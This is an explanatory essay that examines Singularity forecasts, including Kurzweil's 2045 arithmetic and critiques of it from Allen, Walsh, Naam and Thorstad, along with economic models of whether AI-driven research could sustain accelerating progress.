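# Criticisms of Singularity timelines and of the legal, financial and ethical problems they are said to neglect

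## What Singularity timelines predict and how the dates are calculated

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which machines surpass human intelligence and technology begins to change faster than people can follow. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and several have predicted when it will happen. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google, made the best-known predictions. He expects human-level artificial intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, which he defines as a period when machine intelligence far exceeds that of all humans combined and people merge with it. Other forecasters define the word differently, or avoid it and predict when superintelligence will arrive, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Critics say that the dates are too early and that the forecasters give too little weight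 to law, money and ethics.

### From Good to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of progress approaching "some essential singularity". He seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later authors usually date it to 1965). He began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he defined it as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good called the resulting runaway process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

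Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularised the name and gave new dates for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty years, he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If the Singularity did not happen, he wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it, leaving very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". His talk notes, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), kept the original range.

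The Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the risks of an intelligence explosion, expected one but said it did not know when it would come. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight. If so, the date can't be calculated from trends in hardware prices.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2029, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a thousand human brains. He also predicted that machines would by then routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell the machine from a person. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he kept the end of the 2020s for the Turing test, which he treats as the mark of human-level intelligence, and set 2045 for the Singularity. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), but the publisher's summary describes 2045 differently, saying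 that people will by then connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence "a millionfold". The 2005 figure was a billion, and it compared the machine intelligence the world produces in a year with all human intelligence combined.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's dates rest on a general claim he made in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), that evolution, in which he includes technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so better computers make further improvements come sooner. He added a second feedback, in which computing attracts more money as it gets cheaper and the money speeds up improvement, so the growth rate itself increases.

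His main evidence is price-performance, the amount of computation an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. He plotted 49 machines, from the calculators of the 1890 US census onward, and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Much of the dispute turns on the shape of such curves, and three shapes matter.

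- **Exponential growth.** The quantity x rises at a rate proportional to its own size, dx/dt = kx, and so doubles in a fixed time. At one doubling a year it grows a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. It never becomes infinite.
- **Hyperbolic growth.** The rate rises with the square of the size, dx/dt = kx², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, and the curve reaches infinity at year twenty. This is a singularity in the mathematician's sense.
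- **Logistic growth, or the S-curve.** Here dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L), where L is a ceiling. While x is small the term x/L is close to zero and the curve looks exponential. Yearly gains start to shrink once x passes half of L, and the curve then flattens out.

Kurzweil's book explains the word "singularity" with a hyperbola, y = 1/x, which becomes infinite at a specific point. His law, however, yields a double exponential, in which the doubling time shrinks gradually and the quantity stays finite at every date. He acknowledges this, saying that growth will look vertical only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. A hyperbola would determine the date of the singularity, but on Kurzweil's curve somebody has to choose a level and find the year in which the curve reaches it. The "knee of the curve", the point at which he says exponential growth turns explosive, does not identify a year either,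 because its position depends on the scale of the axes.

The 2001 essay prints the curve as a formula, which makes it possible to check. In simplified form, the power of ten for calculations per second per 1,000 dollars is 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. For the year 2000 that gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. The essay puts one human brain per 1,000 dollars around 2023 and the whole human race per 1,000 dollars around 2049, and the formula reproduces both dates. (The algebra that leads up to it contains a slip. The simplified solution has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential. The model's starting equations do give a double exponential, so the dates survive.)

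Kurzweil partly accepts the objection that real growth runs into limits. He wrote that each particular technology follows an S-curve, and that Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on a chip, would be finished by 2019. In his account, growth continues because a new technology takes over as the old one flattens. By his count, computing had already passed through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and three-dimensional circuits would come next. The long exponential is therefore a chain of S-curves, and it holds only if each successor arrives in time. The evidence that the next one will is the four past transitions between technologies.

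### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil gets the year 2045 from a short calculation. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

1. One brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 Kurzweil had multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶.
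2. Ten billion brains, a round figure for humanity, therefore perform about 10²⁶.
3. By the mid-2040s, 1,000 dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, up from somewhat over 100 billion in 2005. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of 1,000 dollars.
5. A year's production will then amount to 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

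The arithmetic holds, and the result matches the "one billion times" that Kurzweil, in the questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near*, gives for 2045. The growth rate hidden in step 3 deserves a closer look. Kurzweil's writings contain several milestones for what 1,000 dollars will buy:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Equivalent in human brains | Where the figure appears |
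|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10¹⁶ | 1 | Kurzweil, questions and answers, 2005 |
| 2023 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 | Kurzweil, essay, 2001 |
| 2030 | about 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | Kurzweil, questions and answers, 2005 |
| early 2030s | 10¹⁷ | 10 | AI Impacts, from the 2005 book |
| mid-2040s | 10²⁶ | 10 billion | AI Impacts, from the 2005 book |
| 2049 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10 billion | Kurzweil, essay, 2001 |

Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ means multiplying by ten billion, which takes 33 doublings. Kurzweil's 2005 dates, 2020 and 2045, require price-performance to double every nine months. The essay that gave 2023 for the first milestone put the second at 2049, which implies a doubling every nine months or so. Pairing 2023 with 2045 gives eight months, but this is a little unfair to Kurzweil because it mixes two forecasts. All these rates are faster than the yearly doubling he reported at the time. If price-performance doubled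 every year from 2020, 1,000 dollars would buy 10²⁶ only in 2053, and if it doubled every two years, only in 2086. The 2045 date therefore requires the doubling time to keep shrinking for decades, and measured price-performance has grown more slowly than the schedule requires.

The milestones are also inconsistent. For the years around 2030, one text gives 10¹⁹ and another gives 10¹⁷, which is a hundred times lower. Starting from the lower figure, the curve would have to double about thirty times in about fourteen years, or at least once every six months.

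Nobody knows how much computation a brain performs, and Kurzweil concedes that estimates vary widely, but an error in his estimate changes the predicted date only slightly because he assumes that computing power doubles so quickly. If the brain needs a thousand times more computation than he assumed, computing power must double ten more times, which takes about seven years at the pace he requires. An error in the growth rate changes the date far more, as the dates of 2053 and 2086 show.

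The date of 2045 depends on Kurzweil's judgement that the Singularity requires a year's production of computing to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. A threshold of a million would have put the date around 2038. By the same arithmetic, a year's production will match all human brains in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil declines to call that the Singularity because it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why the events of the mid-2040s would count as a disruptive transformation but those of the early 2030s would not.

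Kurzweil has always held that his forecast requires software as well as hardware, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He said that brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year and that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts pointed out that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the hardware schedule, so his argument cannot establish that the software will be ready on time. The leading AI systems of the 2020s learned from enormous quantities of text and other data rather than from a model of the brain. This weakens Kurzweil's account of how human-level AI would come about, though his date for it has yet to be tested.

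### Forecasts that rest on automated research

The 2045 calculation is also odd because it leaves out the process that Kurzweil says will mark the Singularity. Like Good, he describes machines that have access to their own design and improve it in an ever faster cycle, but he calculates the date by multiplying a price trend by a budget. He also leaves sixteen years between human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends past the event that, by Good's reasoning, should break them.

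Newer forecasts base the date on how much faster AI research will go once AI systems do it, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. If automated researchers work ten times as fast as human ones, five years of progress takes six months. Chips still matter in these forecasts because research needs computing power, but the date no longer depends mainly on the price of a calculation. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a leading laboratory whose AI agents take over first the programming and then the research itself, with superintelligence following within about a year. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, based a 2026 essay on the same mechanism.

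Kurzweil extrapolates from a record of more than a century, which critics can check. A forecast that relies on automated research depends on when AI systems will be able to do the research, how much they will speed it up, and whether the remaining problems get harder as the easy ones are solved. No comparably long record exists for any of these. Evidence about how fast chips improve therefore does little to support or weaken *AI 2027*, whether or not it matches Kurzweil's assumptions.

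### The 2026 declarations

In 2026 several heads of technology companies went from predicting the singularity to saying it had arrived. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both claimed this in July. Altman added that there was no single tipping point, only "one crazy exponential". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, was more guarded, saying humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year.

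The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney objected that "singularity", as people now use it, is undefined or misused. Kurzweil himself had remarked in 2001 that the word has "divergent definitions", in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier reproduced in the forum thread *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked*. Vinge defined it more strictly, treating superhuman intelligence as essential and holding that without such intelligence the world would have only a glut of technical riches.

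Vinge's later work gives some support to a speaker who says that the singularity has "begun". His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) allowed for a "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end people may dispute. On that reading, 2026 could turn out to have been the start, but a claim this vague is nearly impossible to refute in the meantime. It also doesn't support Kurzweil, whose forecast of 2045 would have been wrong by nineteen years if the Singularity in his sense had arrived in 2026. More plausibly, the executives mean something weaker, such as rapid progress in which AI already takes part, and in that case their statements have no bearing on whether 2045 is a good forecast.

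### Two criticisms of neglect

The charge that Singularity forecasters neglect law, money and ethics combines two claims. The **delay claim** is that legal, financial or ethical obstacles will delay the Singularity beyond the forecast dates. The **displacement claim** is that focusing on superintelligence draws attention away from existing problems.

The forecasters have briefly addressed the delay claim. Vinge argued that the economic and military advantages of automation are so great that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument applies only to a ban in one country. It doesn't cover how long someone else would take, or the effects of lawsuits, licensing rules or a shortage of capital. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil replied to "the Criticism from the Likelihood of Government Regulation" and to another criticism about the divide between rich and poor.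 His calculation, though, has no term for law and only one for money, the trillion dollars a year. Cutting that spending to a tenth would delay the date by little more than two years. Financial problems could delay it more by slowing the growth rate, since Kurzweil says rising investment makes the doublings come faster.

A rule that keeps AI out of hospitals slows diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, without slowing its invention. A forecast of when a laboratory will first build a superintelligent system could still be right despite such a rule. The rule is a bigger problem for Kurzweil's forecast, because he defines the Singularity by an irreversible change in human life, which requires people to use the machines.

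The displacement claim is that Singularity predictions draw attention away from nearer problems. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* prompted public warnings from Musk and Bill Gates, The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reported that many prominent AI researchers regarded his basic views as implausible, or as a distraction from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. They pointed out that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. That part of their reasoning is now dated, but the worry about attention does not depend on it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, says he promises a world without poverty, disease or want after the Singularity. Someone who expects that by 2045 has less reason to spend the intervening years on slower remedies.

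Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. If courts and lenders hold AI back, that supports the delay claim but not the displacement claim. The displacement claim could be true even if Kurzweil's 2029 date is exactly right, because governments might still have spent the years before it worrying about the wrong things.

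## Theoretical arguments that self-improvement slows down

Some critics dispute the forecast dates without mentioning law or money. They argue that intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises, so progress slows down even if nobody obstructs it. Much of this argument is older than today's AI systems.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made the best-known version of this case in an October 2011 magazine article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Programmers could get the software by learning in detail how the brain works, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch, but Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely to succeed by 2045.

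Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011) that brain science had barely begun to explain human thought and that it advances irregularly. Nobody could have predicted when long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together, would be discovered. Copying a brain would require much of the same missing knowledge, they wrote, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how each one behaves. AI research at the time also looked far from building human-level intelligence from scratch, and they saw no sign that it was improving exponentially.

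The complexity brake is Allen and Greaves's reason for not expecting science to speed up. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Under Kurzweil's law each advance makes the next one easier, but Allen and Greaves thought each advance exposes a harder problem, in both neuroscience and AI. Their argument was qualitative, and AI Impacts pointed out that this is a weakness, because nobody can tell whether slow progress will reach the Singularity by a given year without figures for its speed and the distance left.

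Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay. As an example of progress in software, he gave a production planning optimisation problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression, roughly half of it concerning the brain. He concluded that the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, each of which researchers need to understand only once.

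Both replies are weaker than they look. The planning problem shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips when the problem has a precise definition and a checkable answer, but in 2011 nobody could say whether intelligence was a problem of that kind. The genome argument limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, but not the time people will take to find those instructions or work out what they do.

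The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) made a better objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He argued that people do not need to understand the brain at all, because they can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, and AI advanced by a different method, but his general point held up, and Allen and Greaves were wrong to claim that software progress depends on brain science. Developers built large language models without a detailed theory of how the brain produces language, and they still cannot explain in detail how their own networks produce it.

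The rest of their argument still holds. Cheaper hardware alone doesn't determine when the Singularity will happen, and the complexity brake could apply beyond brain research to any field in which the easy discoveries come first, including language model research.

### Walsh's case against a runaway

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, developed this broader version in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He predicted superhuman machines in 30 or 40 years (2046 to 2056), but doubted that a machine able to redesign itself would then grow exponentially more intelligent.

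He began with two mathematical quibbles. Most proponents predict exponential growth, which is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale, since an exponential curve becomes a straight line on a logarithmic one. He then assumed for the sake of argument that some reasonable scale of intelligence exists. This is a major assumption, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, and without one "exponentially more intelligent" has no definite meaning.

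The first of six arguments is that speed is not intelligence. Walsh, adapting an idea of Vinge's, remarked that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and that people need years of experience and training as well as quick brains. This is a good argument against using chip speeds to forecast human-level AI. It is weaker once AI reaches that level, because a machine that can already do research would get more done by running faster.

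Walsh also objected to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. Intelligence runs along a spectrum from cockroach to mouse to human, and authors who say that a runaway begins at "human level" rarely say whether they mean the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived. Proponents answer that only humans can design new intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes the conclusion, because nobody knows whether people are intelligent enough to design a machine that could start the process. Forecasts like *AI 2027* use a more practical threshold, when machines can do the work of AI researchers. After that, the supply of researchers depends on chips instead of people, which would matter even if the human mind were not special. Walsh's argument allows for such a threshold, since he concedes that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point.

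An argument he rated among the strongest distinguishes the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at it. By 2016 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, but people, not speech recognisers, had done the difficult work of improving deep learning. People also struggle to improve themselves. They learn a particular skill far more easily than they learn how to learn, and average IQ has risen only slowly over a century. The distinction is sound, but the speech recogniser is no longer a typical example. Language models can write and test code, which makes up much of AI research, so for them the two abilities overlap.

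Walsh illustrated diminishing returns with a machine of intelligence 1 that gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. It can improve forever without exceeding 2. However, this result depends on how fast the gains shrink. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on, each is smaller than the last but their sum grows without limit, so diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling.

Walsh also suggests that intelligence itself may have limits. Some come from physics, such as the speed of light, and complex systems sometimes have other, unexpected ones. For example, primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and this pattern suggests that a person can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh accepts that human intelligence may be far below the limit or close to it, so his argument can't be used to estimate when a singularity would happen.

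His last argument comes from the theory of computation. Some problems need an amount of computing that grows faster than exponentially with their size, and others no computer can solve at all, so exponential progress in hardware will not solve them. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, replies that the theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, and practical users rarely need either. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a textbook intractable problem. Programmers have nonetheless solved a case with 85,900 cities, and by 2007 had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible. Chess and Go are hard in the same theoretical sense, and computers beat the best human players at both. Walsh anticipated part of this reply and argued that even approximate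 methods have limits. They do, but people have the same limits, and a machine could overtake us long before it reached them.

### Naam's square law

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes two posts in which Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, used computational chemistry to quantify the worry about hard problems. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, but they still struggle because the computing they need grows much faster than the size of the systems they want to simulate. Even with their fastest and least accurate methods, it grows with the square of the system's size.

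Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of that mind's capability. If makers of capability 1 build a machine of capability 2, it can do twice the work they can, but that is only enough to design a machine of capability √2, or about 1.4. The new machine is more capable than the original makers but only about 70% as capable as its designer, so Naam concludes that this is "not escape velocity."

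By the same rule, makers of capability 1 could have designed only a machine of capability 1, yet in this example they have built a machine of capability 2. In a follow-up post, Naam instead assumes that an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. If difficulty grows quadratically, the successive intelligences are then 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4. Capability no longer falls from one machine to the next, but it levels off at four times that of the makers. Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly rules out a runaway.

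Gwern objected that the calculation holds resources fixed. Each machine gets the same computing power and the same time, whereas a capable machine could earn, buy or build more. The calculation also has each machine, in effect, starting from nothing. If each one instead builds on its predecessors' work, the ceiling disappears. Suppose reaching intelligence I takes a total effort of I², and an intelligence of I supplies effort at the rate I. Then 2I × dI/dt = I, which gives dI/dt = 1/2, so intelligence grows linearly without limit. Naam would still be right that there is no explosion, but progress would not stall as he claimed.

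The philosopher David Thorstad brought several of these objections together in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, which he thinks is implausible because good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run short, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance. He therefore places the burden of proof on the hypothesis's defenders, and argues that the two most careful philosophers among them, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, have not met it.

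Thorstad is right that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an intelligence explosion. But his examples of slowing progress come from fields in which people do the research. People don't get much smarter as their field advances, and the number of researchers grows slowly. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI removing these limits, so past slowdowns are relevant evidence but not decisive.

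### One equation for both sides

A single equation covers most of this dispute. Let A stand for capability and suppose that

dA/dt = A^φ.

The exponent φ (phi) tells us how strongly progress feeds on itself. If capability rises by 1%, the pace of improvement rises by about φ%. The solution, starting from A = 1, is A^(1−φ) = 1 + (1−φ)t, except when φ is exactly 1. Three cases show the range:

| Time t | φ = 0.5: A = (1 + t/2)² | φ = 1: A = e^t | φ = 1.5: A = (1 − t/2)^−2 |
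|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

All three start at the same pace. With φ = 0.5, capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls, halving by the time A reaches 4. With φ = 1, the growth rate stays constant. With φ = 1.5, it doubles by the time A reaches 4 and keeps rising until the curve becomes infinite at t = 2. No real machine would become infinite, so some limit outside the equation would have to slow the growth first. Kurzweil does not expect infinity either. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he likened the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outsider can hardly see.

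Naam's assumption fits into the same scheme. If the effort needed to reach a level of intelligence grows as the p-th power of that level, and machines build on earlier work, then φ = 2 − p. Quadratic difficulty (p = 2) therefore gives φ = 0, the straight line, while linear difficulty (p = 1) gives φ = 1. An explosion requires difficulty that grows more slowly than linearly. Walsh's ceiling does not fit, because A grows without limit for every value of φ. A ceiling needs an extra term, like the one in the S-curve.

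Two opposing effects determine φ. Easy ideas are found first, which makes each further improvement harder and lowers φ. More capable machines do more and better research, which raises it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* traces the single-equation version to the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, and says the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The economist Noah Smith reached the same view of the 2026 debate in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, adding that "only time will tell" which is stronger.

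Theory can't settle which effect is stronger, because that depends on how many good ideas about AI remain and how much a cleverer researcher helps in finding them, and nobody can deduce either. Walsh's quibble about scales implies that the choice of units matters too. Growth that has φ = 1 on one scale has φ = 0 on the logarithm of that scale, although a curve that becomes infinite at t = 2 does so on both.

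Even with good data, it would be hard to tell whether φ is above 1 when it is close to 1. By t = 10, capability has grown about 14,000-fold if φ is 0.99, 22,000-fold if it is 1, and 38,000-fold if it is 1.01. Measurements of capability are so rough that an observer could easily take all three for the same exponential. Yet capability becomes infinite at t = 100 if φ is 1.01 and stays finite at the two lower values. The exponent may also change over time.

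Progress can still be fast in calendar time when φ is below 1, because the equation leaves out inputs from outside the loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes this point about the finding that research productivity has fallen in many industries. Each improvement can take more work while improvements arrive faster, provided that enough extra people or machines work in parallel and share what they find. AI companies have been adding researchers and chips very quickly. The equation describes what would happen if they stopped adding them and left the machines to carry on.

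### Bottlenecks

Research consists of many steps, and speeding up some of them doesn't shorten the others. A project might take 100 days, with 90 spent on thinking and programming and 10 on waiting for experiments to run. If machines do the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a little over five times faster. If they do it a hundred times as fast, it takes 10.9 days. However fast the machines get, the experiments still take 10 days, so the project can't be sped up more than tenfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

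*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines what could slow self-improvement down. Tom Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the paper with eight other economists. Human researchers could be the bottleneck if machines lack taste, the judgement about which ideas to pursue. Computing power could be too scarce for running experiments, running the automated researchers or training the finished model. Good data could also run short.

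The need for experiments is the most serious of these for a forecast like *AI 2027*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. A hundred times as many automated researchers would have to share the same chips. They might need fewer experiments if they chose them better, which would ease the bottleneck. So the dispute is over how far thinking can replace experimenting. Two of the co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate this in an earlier paper, but their results were inconclusive.

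Some research also has to happen in order. If an idea depends on the result of one experiment, ten thousand copies of a researcher will not get to it any sooner than one. Philip Trammell, another of the co-authors, argued in a July 2026 report for the research group Epoch AI that constraints of this kind could delay a singularity even after machines have taken over research and development. (*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper of September 2026, lists the report among its references.)

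A bottleneck can also lie inside the software. Suppose training a model involves two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Progress looks explosive while that process gets cheaper, but stops once its cost is negligible, because the other process then accounts for nearly all of the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think such spurts are likely. Some components also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving the code can at most double its efficiency.

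Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation start-up Mechanize, applied similar reasoning to the economy as a whole. He told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that talk of an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Growth depended on engines together with changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities.

Bottleneck arguments show that a limit exists but not how large it is. In the example above, the limit is a tenfold speed-up, and most people would call ten years of AI progress in one year an explosion. If waiting took up half of the time instead of a tenth, the limit would be a twofold speed-up. Assessing these arguments therefore requires an estimate of the share of research time that nobody can speed up, and that share will change as laboratories reorganise their work around automated researchers.

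### An attempt to estimate the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the loop. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any feedback and others only for full automation. Self-sustaining acceleration corresponds to φ above 1. Machines could do all of the research while φ stayed below 1, which leaves a gap in Good's argument that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

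In one model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

1. **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing a developer needs to reach a given capability. The economists take both to be tripling every year, which makes the ratio 1.
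2. **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and 6.5 is the number of points by which the score rises when efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.
3. **The response of research effort to capability** is the unknown. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

One extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

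The economists could only roughly estimate the actual gain per point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when AI gave engineers no clear benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over that period, Anthropic's staff came to report that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below 15%, and the economists think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. They conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself but was getting stronger.

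The gap between the 9% estimate and the 15% threshold depends on inputs that the economists themselves describe as very uncertain, so it does not prove that there will be no explosion. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If that figure is used and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, and the conclusion is reversed. But if the staff's real gain was twofold, the estimate falls to about 4% and the loop is too weak at either rate of efficiency growth. Cunningham and Whitfill, in a note that METR (2026) published, called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Naam was more confident in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), and put the shortfall at a factor of five to ten.

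The calculation also leaves out revenue. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Including this financial loop makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, though the economists expect it to work more slowly than the research loop.

In November 2026, METR reported on eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but had no confidence in that finding. The doubled pace is good evidence that the feedback exists, but it doesn't show that φ is above 1, because a weak loop can also raise the pace.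 To test that, a company would have to stop adding people and chips and see whether the pace keeps rising, which no company has done.

Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that acceleration could be real but narrow. The self-improvement loop needs only the skills that help to improve algorithms. If those skills improve quickly and others do not, AI could become extraordinary at programming and mathematics while progress in messier work stays slow. Kurzweil's Singularity would need broad acceleration, because it transforms the whole of human life.

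### Patel's answers to his objectors

Dwarkesh Patel rejects the idea that the acceleration would stay narrow. He expects superintelligence by 2030 and has recorded answers to objections to his essay on the subject. His basic claim, as Noahpinion quotes it, is that AI research resembles mathematics because someone can check the answers and give AI systems thousands of rounds of practice. In every such field, he says, AI systems have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. Once they match the best human AI researchers, he says, each automated researcher will do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human, since it works ten times as fast and never stops.

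Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, begins with a reader called Jim, who uses AI every day at work and sees no sign of recursive self-improvement. Patel largely agrees, saying that current systems are worse than people at almost everything and that well-defined coding tasks are a small part of the economy. But his forecast only requires AI to be good at AI research, not at Jim's job. He argues that such AI could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be good at jobs in general.

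This answers Jim, but the argument now depends entirely on the claim that AI research has checkable answers. Another objector, Cindy Wu, disputed that claim. She argued that before anyone can improve a score, someone has to define it so that a machine cannot raise it by cheating, and that turning vague goals into reliable scores is most of the work of building general AI. In her view, Patel skips the hard part by saying that AI will automate the data.

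Patel replied that good measures of general progress already exist. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the error on text that the model has never seen is a precise measure of success. He also suggested measuring how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a system trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that good methods carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for generating images too.

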